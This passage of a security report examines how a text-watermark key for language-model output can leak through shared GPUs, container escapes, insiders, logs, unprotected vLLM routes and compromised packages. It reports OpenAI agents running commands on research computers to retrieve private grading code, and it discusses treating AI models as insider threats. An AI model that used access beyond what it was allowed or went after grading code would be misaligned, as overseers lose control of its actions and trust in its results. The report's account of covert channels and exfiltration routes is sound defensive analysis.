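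It's hard to estimate how common such flaws are. Ibrahim and colleagues ran more than 12 million tests in 24 hours on the code that loads model files in Ollama's format, many of them with damaged files, and found no crash or memory error. The flaw Cyera found was in a later step, the conversion of a file Ollama had already accepted, so testing the loader alone would have missed it.

### Another tenant of the same GPU

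Some cloud services let several customers run programs on one GPU. *LeftoverLocals* (Trail of Bits, January 2024) showed that on some GPU models, one program could read data that another had left in local memory, a small, fast area where a GPU program keeps the numbers it is working on. The flaw, CVE-2023-4969, arose because the affected GPUs didn't clear this memory before the next program used it. An attacker needed only permission to run ordinary GPU programs on the same device.

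On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers could read about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a program. For a model with 7 billion parameters and roughly 33 layers, the leak came to about 181 megabytes per query. Most of it was fragments of weights and intermediate results, but the input to the model's last layer was only about 4 kilobytes, so it fitted entirely into local memory. The attacker could identify which public model the victim was using, download its weights, repeat the last step of the calculation and read the victim's chat almost word for word.

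Trail of Bits observed the leak on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google confirmed it for some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and a test of an Intel GPU found no leak. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, notes that the tests didn't show the problem on NVIDIA devices, which make up most of the GPUs in large AI data centers.

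LeftoverLocals could have exposed a watermark key only if the operator shared an affected GPU with strangers and the watermark program put the key into local memory. Many operators wouldn't have met these conditions. Some watermarking code runs entirely on the main processor. A GPU program may keep a single-number key in a register, a storage slot next to the arithmetic units, which LeftoverLocals didn't read. If only the seeds reach the GPU, a thief would learn the green lists for the contexts whose seeds they caught, but the hash function would still hide the key.

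AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, first published in February 2025, describes a similar flaw that could let a program read data left in global memory, the GPU's large main memory. Tensors are normally stored there, so a tensor with the watermark key could have remained readable after the server shut down or unloaded the model. AMD fixed the flaw in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel. AMD doesn't believe the flaw affected products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing, so the risk applied mainly to graphics cards and personal computers.

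In response to LeftoverLocals, AMD created an operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them, according to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes a similar feature that clears both local memory and registers between jobs. These measures reduce speed because programs have to take turns. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* says that an administrator has to turn on the protective mode it describes, so an operator who shares an AMD GPU among customers can't assume it is on.

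Researchers have also found leaks between tenants of NVIDIA hardware, but these reveal much less. *PAGE404* (2026) examines Multi-Instance GPU, a feature that divides one NVIDIA GPU into separate partitions. A program in one partition can measure delays in a shared mechanism that moves data between the main processor's memory and the GPU's. From these delays, it can identify the kind of work running in another partition with around 90% accuracy or more, and estimate how many tokens a language model has processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

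*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that a tenant can learn something about another tenant's model even when each has a whole GPU, because the GPUs share the server's main memory. The attacker times reads from their own part of this memory, which slow down when a model on another GPU is busy. The researchers used these delays to rank a model's answers by length almost perfectly, for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When the tenants were on separate memory controllers, the attacker's rankings were no better than guesses.

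Neither technique reads the other tenant's data, so neither would reveal a watermark key, but a thief who already has a key could use either one to send it out, because two cooperating programs can use the delays to exchange messages. The timing channel between GPUs carries 20 bits per second, so a malicious program inside the inference server could pass a 240-byte key to an accomplice in 96 seconds. The *PAGE404* channel carries 8,100 bits per second, so the same key would take about a quarter of a second, plus time to correct a 4% error rate. A firewall can't block these transfers because nothing crosses the network.

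### Privileged containers and container escapes

Containers on the same machine share one operating-system kernel, which controls what the programs in each container can access. An inference server in a container runs as an ordinary process on the host. On Linux, the host's administrator account, root, can normally attach a debugger to any process and read its memory, so it can obtain the key without the inference server's passwords or access to the secret store.

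A privileged container has nearly all of these rights. Operators use such containers for jobs like installing GPU drivers and monitoring hardware. If one runs on the same host as the inference server, whoever controls it can generally read the server's memory, either directly or by first taking over the host. A flaw in a monitoring tool that runs in a privileged container can therefore expose the watermark key, even though the tool isn't involved in generating text.

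An ordinary container doesn't have such rights, but it can gain them through a flaw in the surrounding software. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a 2025 flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the host's GPUs. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program as root on the host. This program took settings from the container image, the package of files from which a container starts. Whoever prepared the image could use those settings to make the setup program load their own code, which then ran as root on the host.

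The security company Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025 at a hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published a bulletin about it (CVE-2025-23266) on 15 July. It affected all versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one operating mode. The CVE Program's record includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made three days after the bulletin. The assessment lists no exploitation and a "total" technical impact, but it does not cover any later attacks.

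According to Wiz, a malicious customer of a cloud service with shared GPU machines could have used the flaw to steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the same machine. The customer could also have reached a watermark key in the memory of an inference server on that machine, if the operator let untrusted containers run beside the server. A provider that reserves whole machines for its own software would have been safe from other customers, but not from a tampered image in its own collection. Wiz points out that the attack arrived inside the container image, so the affected machine didn't have to be reachable from the internet.

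The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE also lists data tampering as a possible effect. An intruder with root access can therefore bypass the watermark as well as expose the key.

A year earlier, Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. It concludes that containers alone are not a strong security barrier and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container gains control of the virtual machine it runs in but not of the others. This protects the key only if the inference server and the untrusted container run in different virtual machines. Anyone with root on the physical host can usually read the virtual machines' memory too, unless the machines run in a trusted execution environment, which keeps that memory encrypted.

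### Insiders and AI agents

Some people can read the key without exploiting a flaw. Engineers who keep an inference service running may have permission to open a shell (a command line on the server) or attach a debugger when something goes wrong. Administrators of the secret store can read the key there. When a cloud partner runs the model on its own hardware, some of the partner's staff may have similar rights.

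An operator counting the people who can obtain the key therefore has to include more than those on the secret store's access list. Suppose 12 people may read the key's entry in the store, but 200 engineers can log in as root on the inference machines. All 200 can read the key from memory, and the secret store records none of these reads. Someone without root access may also be able to read the key from a shell under the server's own user account, as in the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, unless the operator has restricted debugging.

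RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for its work on model weights, and they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND defines five security levels, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. A system at the second level can stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, but that level doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of its biggest remaining risks. Protection against insiders begins at the third level, which includes cutting the number of people with access to the weights, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and letting staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. These measures also help against outsiders who have stolen an employee's login.

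Some of the experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The same dispute could arise over access to inference servers, because engineers take longer to repair a failing server if they can't look inside it.

RAND's advice applies only partly to a watermark key, because it relies in part on the weights being large, and a key is small. The report notes that even a model's architecture, which is much less information than the weights, can leave a company in an engineer's head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how to protect the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The experts in that study rated human and organizational weaknesses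 as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of skill. The main remedy it proposes is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people and machines have all of it.

A watermark key is as easy to carry away as a new training method, which researchers have to discuss in order to use. But the key is easier to compartmentalize because it is a random number that nobody needs to know to run the watermark. Software can generate it and deliver it to the server without showing it to anyone. This also reduces accidental leaks, and RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to people who mean no harm. For instance, an engineer inspecting a faulty logits processor during a video call could otherwise show the key to everyone on the call. Hiding the key in normal operation doesn't stop someone who deliberately reads the server's memory.

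AI agents that work on a company's machines can pose a similar risk. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organizations using AI models in high-stakes settings should treat them as insider risks, because the models could misuse their access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also lists agents inside an organization as potential insider threats. The OpenAI account doesn't mention watermark keys. The agents could have reached one only if staff had put it on those research computers, perhaps to test a detector, or if the agents could have moved from there to the servers that answer customers.

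### Would an attacker bother with the watermark key?

An intruder who can read a server's memory can usually do more damage than stealing the watermark key, such as reading customers' conversations, taking credentials that open other systems, or trying to copy the model's weights. Most criminals would find any of these more profitable, because the key doesn't give access to anything. An operator has little reason to build defenses against container escapes just for the key. Software updates, separate machines and limits on root access protect all the secrets on a server.

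An intruder doesn't have to choose between the key and other data. Someone who exploits an over-read gets whatever is in the exposed memory at that moment, and someone who copies a whole process's memory gets the key along with everything else. They can search the copy for the key later, or sell the copy to someone who can use it.

Some attackers may also want the key more than anything else on the server. Stolen conversations don't help someone pass off an invented text as a provider's output, and the weights alone don't produce the watermark. An intruder who controls the server could have it write and watermark the text, but only until the provider removes them, and this may leave traces in the server's records. With the key, they can keep forging on their own computer. The Storm-0558 intruders' key was valuable for a similar reason, because it let them forge tokens that Microsoft's systems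 accepted as genuine. However, that key opened email accounts, so the case doesn't show that attackers would put the same effort into getting a watermark key.

Cyera advised operators whose Ollama servers had been open to the internet to assume that secrets in memory had leaked and to replace them. A stolen API key stops working as soon as its owner cancels it, but text marked with a stolen watermark key remains in doubt even after the key is replaced. After an intrusion, the provider therefore needs to know which servers had the key and the earliest date the intruder could have read it.

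## How does the key leak through logs, saved files and debug endpoints?

A watermark key can also leak from a server without anyone reading its memory. Inference software writes its settings to logs and configuration files, and some servers return those settings to anyone who requests them over the network. Engineers use these records to find faults, so more people can usually read them than can log in to the server. No public report describes a watermark key leaking this way, so the evidence comes from the source code of common inference software and from leaks of other secrets, such as access tokens.

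### Request logs

vLLM can write a line to its log for every request. This is off by default, and when an operator turns it on, the log level determines how much the server records. The levels run from DEBUG, the most detailed, through INFO and WARNING to ERROR. A server set to INFO records INFO messages and everything more serious, but no DEBUG messages. vLLM's help text puts a request's parameters at INFO and the text of the prompt at DEBUG. Production servers rarely run at DEBUG, so the prompt normally stays out of the log.

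A user on vLLM's forum ran into this split by accident. In the thread *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, the user had tried to turn on DEBUG logs but found only the sampling parameters and the model's answers. The user had set `VLLM_LOG_LEVEL` instead of `VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL`, the name in vLLM's help text, so the server probably stayed at INFO.

A watermark setting sent with a request counts as a parameter. It reaches the log in three steps:

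1. The client puts the setting in a request field called `vllm_xargs`. Feldman (2025), in *Expose custom args in OpenAI APIs*, added this field to vLLM so that logits processors and plugins could receive custom arguments over the web interface.
2. vLLM copies the field into `extra_args`, part of an object called `SamplingParams` that also holds settings such as the temperature.
3. If request logging is on, vLLM prints this object at INFO level. vLLM's source code leaves some settings out of the printed form, such as `logit_bias`, but includes `extra_args` in full.

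The field originally accepted only single numbers and text strings. vLLM now accepts lists too, so a SynthID-Text key of 30 integers fits in one argument.

If a client sends the *vllm-sbw* `hash_key` through `vllm_xargs` to a server that logs requests, every log line contains the key, though not the customer's prompt. At ten requests a second, the server logs 864,000 copies of the key a day, which adds up to about 26 million if the operator keeps logs for 30 days.

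Raising vLLM's log level to WARNING removes the request lines, but two other settings that limit logging don't. One caps the length of logged text, but according to Red Hat's documentation it counts only prompt characters or prompt token numbers. The other silences chosen routes, but vLLM's *Logging Configuration* says it affects only the access log, a separate record of which addresses clients called.

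A report in Red Hat's bug tracker describes software that wrote bearer tokens, which work like temporary passwords, and full chat messages to its log. On OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running containers, these log lines went from the program's output to the machine's journal and then to the central logging system. Anyone allowed to read the project's container logs could collect them. The report adds that logs may outlast the tokens they contain. Old logs are a greater risk if they contain a watermark key, because the key doesn't expire.

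### Error reports and traces

Turning off request logging isn't enough to keep the key out of the logs, because vLLM also prints parameters when its engine fails. It logs the engine's configuration and the work in progress at ERROR level, which nearly every server records.

The forum thread *Help with vLLM crashes* contains such a report from December 2025. A user running a large Qwen model on eight GPUs posted the log. The posted start command doesn't turn on request logging, yet the log shows the failed request's sampling parameters, including `extra_args`, the field for custom arguments. That field was empty, so nothing leaked. The log shows only the length of the prompt, 83,338 tokens. According to a comment in the code, vLLM prints only the shape and type of tensors to avoid exposing sensitive data, but custom arguments have no such protection.

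The report prints parameters only for requests that were new in the failing step. A key sent with each request would leak in only some failures, so the problem is easy to miss in testing. An operator who guards crash dumps may also overlook these reports because they look like ordinary log text. The user in the thread had also posted the deployment file, with its environment variables. If the report or the file had contained a watermark key, the user would have published it by asking for help.

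Error-reporting services can collect even more. The Python library for Sentry, a widely used service, by default attaches local variables to each report, which are the values the functions involved were using when the error occurred. If a logits processor fails on an unusual request, these may include the key. The library removes values whose names are on a list. By default, that list includes `password`, `secret` and `api_key`, but not `keys` or `hash_key`.

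Tracing systems can also leak the key, even when no error occurs. They record how long a request spends in each service, and developers can attach details to each step. A developer who attaches all request parameters to diagnose slow requests would also send any key passed in `vllm_xargs` to the tracing system, which an outside company may run.

### Saved configuration files

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, an object called `GenerationConfig` can hold the watermark settings, along with settings such as the temperature and maximum length. In version 4, saving this object writes every setting that differs from its default to a file named `generation_config.json`. The default is no watermark, so the file includes any watermark settings, with the list of keys in plain text. Printing the object produces the same text.

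Whether the key ends up in a saved model's files depends on how the developer supplies the watermark settings. If the program passes them only when it calls the text-generation function, the library doesn't store them with the model. But a developer may add them to the model's default settings to avoid repeating them. Saving the model then puts the key in the same folder as the weights, and uploading that folder to a public site publishes the key. A training run that saves the model every 500 steps would write 20 copies of the key in 10,000 steps. An operator can check whether the installed version of the library saves the key by saving a configuration with made-up numbers and opening the file.

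Compiled code can also contain a copy of the key. vLLM keeps compiled GPU programs in a cache directory to avoid rebuilding them at each start. If a watermark's GPU program treats the key as a fixed constant, the compiler may write the key into the cached file. Programmers can avoid this by passing the key as an ordinary input. vLLM's *Security* advises operators to let only the server's own account read and write the cache, mainly because a tampered cache file can run code.

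### Why secret scanners are likely to miss the key

Many companies run secret scanners, programs that search code, files and logs for credentials. The most reliable method is to look for known formats, such as the AKIA at the start of Amazon's long-term access key identifiers or the `hf_` at the start of Hugging Face's tokens. Some scanners then check with the service that issued a credential whether it still works. A watermark key has no standard prefix, and no outside service can confirm that it is real.

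Scanners also look for text that seems random. A common measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the text made up of the i-th distinct character. Entropy is highest when all characters are equally common. Text made of 64 different characters, as many tokens are, can reach 6 bits per character, but decimal digits can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.32. The general rule in Gitleaks, an open-source scanner, requires more than 3.5 bits, along with a nearby word such as "key" or "secret". No number written in decimal digits can pass that test, however long or random it is.

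Lowering the threshold would cause many false alarms, because logs and code are full of harmless numbers. Another open-source scanner, detect-secrets, reduces the score of all-digit text for this reason. The error log in the forum thread, for example, has a harmless list of 64 integers right after the custom arguments. They are the numbers of the memory blocks assigned to the request, but a scanner would have trouble telling them from a SynthID-Text key.

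An operator could search for the exact numbers in the key, but the scanner would need a copy of the key to do so. A better option is to store the key as text with a distinctive prefix, such as `wmkey_`, and convert it to integers only inside the server. One extra rule would let the scanner find copies of the stored form in code and configuration files. The scanner would still miss copies made after the conversion, such as those in a log of request parameters.

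### Routes that vLLM's API key doesn't protect

An inference server offers its functions at different web addresses, called routes or endpoints. A vLLM operator can require clients to send an API key, a password unrelated to the watermark key. According to vLLM, the server checks this key only on routes that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. Many other routes work without the key.

| Kind of route | Examples | What an outsider could do |
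|---|---|---|
| Running the model | `/invocations`, `/classify`, `/score` | Generate or score text without an account |
| Controlling the server | `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/update_weights` | Interrupt the service or change the model |
| Utilities | `/tokenize`, `/detokenize`, `/version` | Turn text into token numbers; learn the software version |
| Development mode only | `/server_info`, `/collective_rpc`, `/sleep` | Read the configuration; run the engine's internal functions |

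The routes that run the model and the utility routes can help an attacker forge the watermark, although they aren't designed to return its key. `/invocations` reaches the same generation functions as the protected routes, so an outsider could collect thousands of marked answers without an account that the provider could limit. `/tokenize` returns the token numbers that the green lists refer to.

vLLM's own documentation is inconsistent about `/inference/v1/generate`. It lists the route among those that need the API key, but later names it as a way to get around the key. An operator should test each route on the installed version. vLLM also has an optional second interface, gRPC, which runs on its own port and has no login or encryption.

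An operator turns on vLLM's development mode with the variable `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE`, which vLLM warns against ever doing in production. The most powerful route this mode adds is `/collective_rpc`, which lets a caller run the engine's internal functions. Those functions run in the processes that apply the watermark, so an operator who finds this route open to outsiders should assume that the key has leaked. The caller could also have changed how the server generates text.

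### What `/server_info` returns

Cang proposed the `/server_info` route as a simple way to record all the settings used to start a server, so that users could compare runs and repeat experiments. Before that, users had to extract the settings from the log. A key passed as a start-up setting could therefore appear both in the log and at this route.

vLLM's `/server_info` route returns the server's configuration and some environment variables. The code doesn't filter the configuration, and in its JSON format the route converts the whole configuration object to text. That object includes `additional_config`, a field for extra settings that a custom logits processor can read when the server creates the processor. The field is a convenient place for watermark settings, but if the key is stored there, anyone who can reach the route could read it.

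The code lists only environment variables whose names begin with `VLLM_`, and leaves out any whose name contains `KEY`. This filter hides the API key in `VLLM_API_KEY`, but it would not hide a secret called `VLLM_WATERMARK_SEED`, because it checks only the name.

Whether that secret would appear depends on the version. The Python code goes through only the variables that vLLM defines, so it should skip a name that an operator invented. A draft for vLLM's newer Rust front end goes through all variables in the running process. vLLM's developers have since changed those lines, so the finished version may behave differently. The table applies both rules to four names.

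| Variable | Python code | Rust draft |
|---|---|---|
| `VLLM_API_KEY` | Hidden | Hidden |
| `VLLM_WATERMARK_KEY` | Hidden | Hidden |
| `VLLM_WATERMARK_SEED` | Hidden, unless someone adds it to vLLM's own list | Shown |
| `WATERMARK_SEED` | Hidden | Hidden |

An operator could easily choose the third name. According to vLLM's documentation, all of its own variables begin with `VLLM_`, so the prefix looks correct, and watermarking papers often call the secret a seed. A secret stored in such a variable could be safe for months and then leak after an upgrade, even if the operator changed nothing else.

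Environment variables can also reach other machines. When vLLM uses Ray, a system for running one program across several computers, it can copy nearly all the main process's variables to the workers, except a few that belong to each worker and any the operator has excluded by name. Another program running under the same account on a worker machine may then be able to read them. The vLLM project advises operators to keep credentials out of the main process's environment variables, for example by using a secrets manager.

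### An error message that led to a server takeover

A leak can be serious even if the leaked text is not secret. In August 2025, Wiz published a chain of three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) that let an attacker without an account take control of a server.

The flaws were in the part of Triton that runs models written in Python. Triton runs this Python code in a separate process and exchanges data with it through shared memory, an area that both processes can read and write. The area has a long, unique name that outsiders aren't supposed to know. Wiz found that when a client sent a very large request, Triton returned an error message containing the full name.

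Triton also lets clients use their own shared memory, so they don't have to send large inputs over the network. A client registers a memory area by name and then refers to it in requests. Triton didn't check whether the named area belonged to the client or to the server. An attacker who had learned the name of the server's internal area could register it, then read and change its contents through normal requests. By corrupting the data there, the attacker could run code on the server. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07.

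Wiz doesn't mention watermarks. Reading the shared area would probably expose a watermark key only if the operator sent the key to the Python code as an input. But an attacker who can run code inside the server can also search the rest of its memory and alter the watermarking code. Secret scanners and lists of sensitive names would not have flagged the name of a memory area. Operators can reduce this risk by sending clients only a general error and a reference number, and keeping the details in a protected log.

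### How many servers are exposed

These routes matter most on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Most available counts are of Ollama servers. In September 2025, Cisco's security group Talos reported finding more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers through a search engine for internet-connected devices. About 20% had models that strangers could use. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries, more than five times the July 2026 count by Ibrahim and colleagues.

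Much of the difference comes from how the servers were counted. SentinelOne and Censys added up results over 293 days, so their total includes servers that were online only briefly and may count a server more than once if its address changed. The July count was a snapshot of servers visible at about the same time. Talos ran a short search that was not meant to find every server.

These studies don't show how many servers had a watermark key or how many vLLM servers ran in development mode. Probably very few had a key, because many Ollama servers belong to individuals and small teams, while the large providers that watermark their text mostly run their own systems. But the studies found that operators often leave inference servers open to the internet, so a provider can't assume that its staff will never do the same with a test server that holds the real key.

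### Keeping the key out of logs and responses

The most effective fix is to never send the key in a request. The server can load its keys at startup and give each one a label, such as `text-2026-12`. Requests and settings then refer only to the label, so logs of them contain nothing a forger can use. After a leak, the logged labels also show which key marked which answers and when the server stopped using it. An operator of *vllm-sbw* would have to change the package to accept labels.

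The label should be an arbitrary name, not a hash of the key, because anyone who saw the hash of a short key could find the key by hashing every possible key and comparing the results. The server should also choose the label, based on the model or account, so that a customer can't select a key meant for someone else.

The server still has to hold the key and may print it by accident. Many programs try to prevent this by hiding fields whose names suggest they hold secrets. Llama Stack, an open-source framework for building AI applications, has a function that checks whether a field's name contains `api_key`, `api_token`, `password` or `secret`. The names `hash_key` and `keys` contain none of these terms, so the function would not hide a watermark key stored under either name.

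Hiding values by type is more reliable, because renaming a field doesn't remove the protection. Han, a contributor to Llama Stack, changed its sensitive fields to a type called `SecretStr` to keep them out of telemetry, the data a program reports about its own operation. A value of this type appears as asterisks when a program prints it, and code has to call a special function to get the real text. `SecretStr` holds text, so a developer would have to store the list of integers as text or write a similar type for it. The protection ends once the logits processor converts the key to ordinary numbers. The type also can't protect a key that a client sends in `vllm_xargs`, because that key arrives as ordinary numbers.

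Operators can test these measures with a dummy key made of easily recognized numbers. They start a test server with it, send some requests, cause an error, save the configuration and call every route. Then they search all the logs, files, error reports and responses for the numbers. This can uncover unexpected copies of the key, including any introduced by a new software version. The test is safe because the dummy key has never marked any published text.

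For the routes, vLLM recommends a reverse proxy, a server that receives all outside requests and passes on only those for approved routes. The operator should list the routes to allow and block everything else, because a list of routes to block would miss any that a later version adds. A plugin can replace the function behind an approved route, so the list works only if the installed packages can be trusted. If the proxy logs the contents of requests, those logs need the same checks. A firewall also has to stop other machines from connecting to the inference server directly. Otherwise, an intruder in another container on the internal network could bypass the proxy and call `/server_info`.

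## How can a compromised software package steal the key?

Attackers can steal a watermark key without finding a flaw in the inference server if the operator installs a package that contains their code. The server uses many third-party Python packages, and any of them can read a key held in the same process. Since 2022, attackers have slipped malicious code into several widely used AI packages and build tools. Public reports on these attacks don't mention watermark keys, but the code collected other secrets, which suggests that watermark keys are also at risk.

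### Code that runs on import

When a Python program imports a package, Python runs the package's top-level code before the program calls any of its functions. This code runs inside the program's process with the program's permissions. Python doesn't isolate packages from each other, so imported code can read any object in the process, including the configuration object that holds the key and the logits processor that uses it. The `SecretStr` type doesn't prevent this, because any code in the process can call the method that returns the real text.

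If a malicious package loads before the server has fetched the key, it can still prepare to steal it. For example, it can start a background task that checks for the key later, or modify a function that will handle the key. The package could also alter the random numbers used for the watermark without reading or changing the key.

In May 2026, attackers published a version of `mistralai`, the AI company Mistral's Python package, containing malicious code that ran when a program imported the package. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives programs a single interface to many models, was not affected because, according to its *Security Update* on the Mistral attack, it calls Mistral's service directly and never imports the package.

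Some malicious packages run even if no program imports them. Each time Python starts, it reads certain `.pth` files, which normally list folders where Python should look for packages but can also contain code. If a package installs a `.pth` file containing code, that code runs in every program that uses the same Python installation, before the program's own code.

One compromised package is therefore enough to steal the key, and a server may have more than a hundred packages installed. Suppose it has 150, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%.

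### Plugins and caches in vLLM

vLLM can also run code from packages that it would otherwise have no reason to import. A package can declare an entry point, a note in its description that names a function for other software to call. Hugging Face's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin* explains that vLLM scans all installed packages for entry points in certain groups when it starts, and calls the functions it finds. Functions in the general group run in every worker process before vLLM loads the model, and they can change vLLM's internals.

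This is convenient for developers. The guide describes a plugin that once needed its own Docker container and now needs only an ordinary package installation. But a malicious package also only needs to be installed, and it can arrive as a dependency of another package. Keeping the key in a separate worker process helps against a flaw like the one in Ollama, but it doesn't protect the key from a general plugin, because the plugin runs in the worker too.

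Operators can limit which plugins run by listing the permitted ones in the variable `VLLM_PLUGINS`. If they don't set it, vLLM loads every general plugin it finds. Endpoint plugins, which add web routes to the server, load only if the operator names them, because they expose more of the server to the network, according to vLLM's loader documentation. A general plugin is the more direct threat to a watermark key, because it runs in the process that holds the key and doesn't need a new route.

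The list of permitted plugins doesn't stop code that runs through a normal import or a `.pth` file. It also matches plugins by name, so a malicious new version of a permitted plugin would still load. Vault, a widely used secret store, is stricter. HashiCorp's *Plugin architecture* explains that Vault compares a plugin's file with a checksum when an administrator registers the plugin, and runs the plugin as a separate process.

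vLLM's cache gives malicious code a way to survive the removal of the package that brought it. vLLM loads cache files without checking their integrity, so a tampered file can run code. By default, the cache is in the home directory of the account that runs the server, so a malicious package running under that account can write to it. If the operator then installs a clean version of the package, the altered cache file stays and can run at the next start. A cache folder shared between machines could spread the code to servers that never had the bad package. Operators cleaning up after such an incident should therefore delete the cache as well.

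### torchtriton, December 2022

Most language models run on PyTorch, a software library. Its nightly builds, which are daily test versions, depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which the developers distributed from their own package index. In December 2022, someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python packages. PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's index, so pip, the standard installer, downloaded the fake package instead.

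According to PyTorch, people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. The stable releases were safe. The code collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 other files from the user's home directory, skipping files of about 100 kilobytes or more. It sent them in encrypted DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses. The code ran only when a program imported `triton`, which PyTorch didn't do by default. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data.

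The green-list scheme appeared only in 2023, so this attack could not have stolen a green-list key. Today, the same code could collect a key from an environment variable or a small configuration file, such as `generation_config.json`.

### tj-actions, March 2025

Many software projects build and test their code on runners, temporary machines that start for each job. On GitHub, developers can add ready-made steps called actions to these jobs. One action, `tj-actions/changed-files`, lists the files a developer has changed. More than 23,000 projects used it, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Attackers added code to the action that copied the runner's memory and wrote the secrets from that memory to the job's log, which anyone could read if the project was public.

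The attackers changed the labels of existing versions, from v1 to v45.0.7, to point to their own code, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Projects that had chosen an old version and never updated it therefore ran the malicious code too.

StepSecurity detected the attack when its monitoring tool noticed an unexpected network connection, and it estimates that the attack began at about 16:00 UTC on 14 March. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) recommends checking jobs run up to 12:00 UTC the next day, which suggests that the malicious code was active for at most about 20 hours. The exposed secrets included access keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and private RSA keys. CISA warns that the secrets may be encoded in the logs, so a plain search for a known key could miss it. CISA also says that an earlier compromise of another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`,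 on 11 March may have given the attackers access.

### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build process always installed the newest Trivy release without checking it against a known checksum, so it installed a malicious release that attackers had published. The attackers obtained a token for publishing on PyPI and used it on 24 March to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

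The malicious code in both versions ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 also contained a `.pth` file that ran the code whenever Python started (HiddenLayer, *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). The code collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

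LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the March attack gives about 40 minutes for how long the packages were available, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably better, because PyPI runs the index and breaks the time down by stage. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. The first user report came after 79 minutes. If the rate was steady, there had been about 62,000 downloads by then.

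The second attack began with a leak on 27 May, when a LiteLLM developer accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but didn't do so (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token with full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub.

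The attacker then tried to make the release system build from a malicious code repository. This change needed reviewers' approval, which the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the stolen token to switch off the restriction. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. The attacker could therefore start the release with one engineer's token and approve it with another's.

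Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October and stayed there until 13:23. LiteLLM removed the infected Docker images at 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads, citing Wiz. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

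The October code again ran every time Python started. It took environment variables and cloud credentials, as well as the keys LiteLLM stores for its model providers, according to Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*. It could also load more code from outside (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). On cloud machines, it requested the credentials for the machine's role, which is the set of permissions the operator gives the machine (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*).

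### Which attacks could have reached a watermark key?

The answer depends on where the malicious code ran and where the operator kept the key.

| Attack | Time available | Where the code ran | When it could have reached a watermark key |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Up to 5 days | Linux machines with a PyTorch nightly build | If a production server used the nightly build and had the key in an environment variable or small file |
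| tj-actions | Up to about 20 hours | Build runners | Only if the operator had given the key to a build job |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Machines that installed the package from PyPI | If the key was in an environment variable there, or if stolen credentials opened the secret store |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 40 minutes for Docker images | Machines that installed the package or ran an infected image | As in March; also from memory, if the attacker loaded further code |

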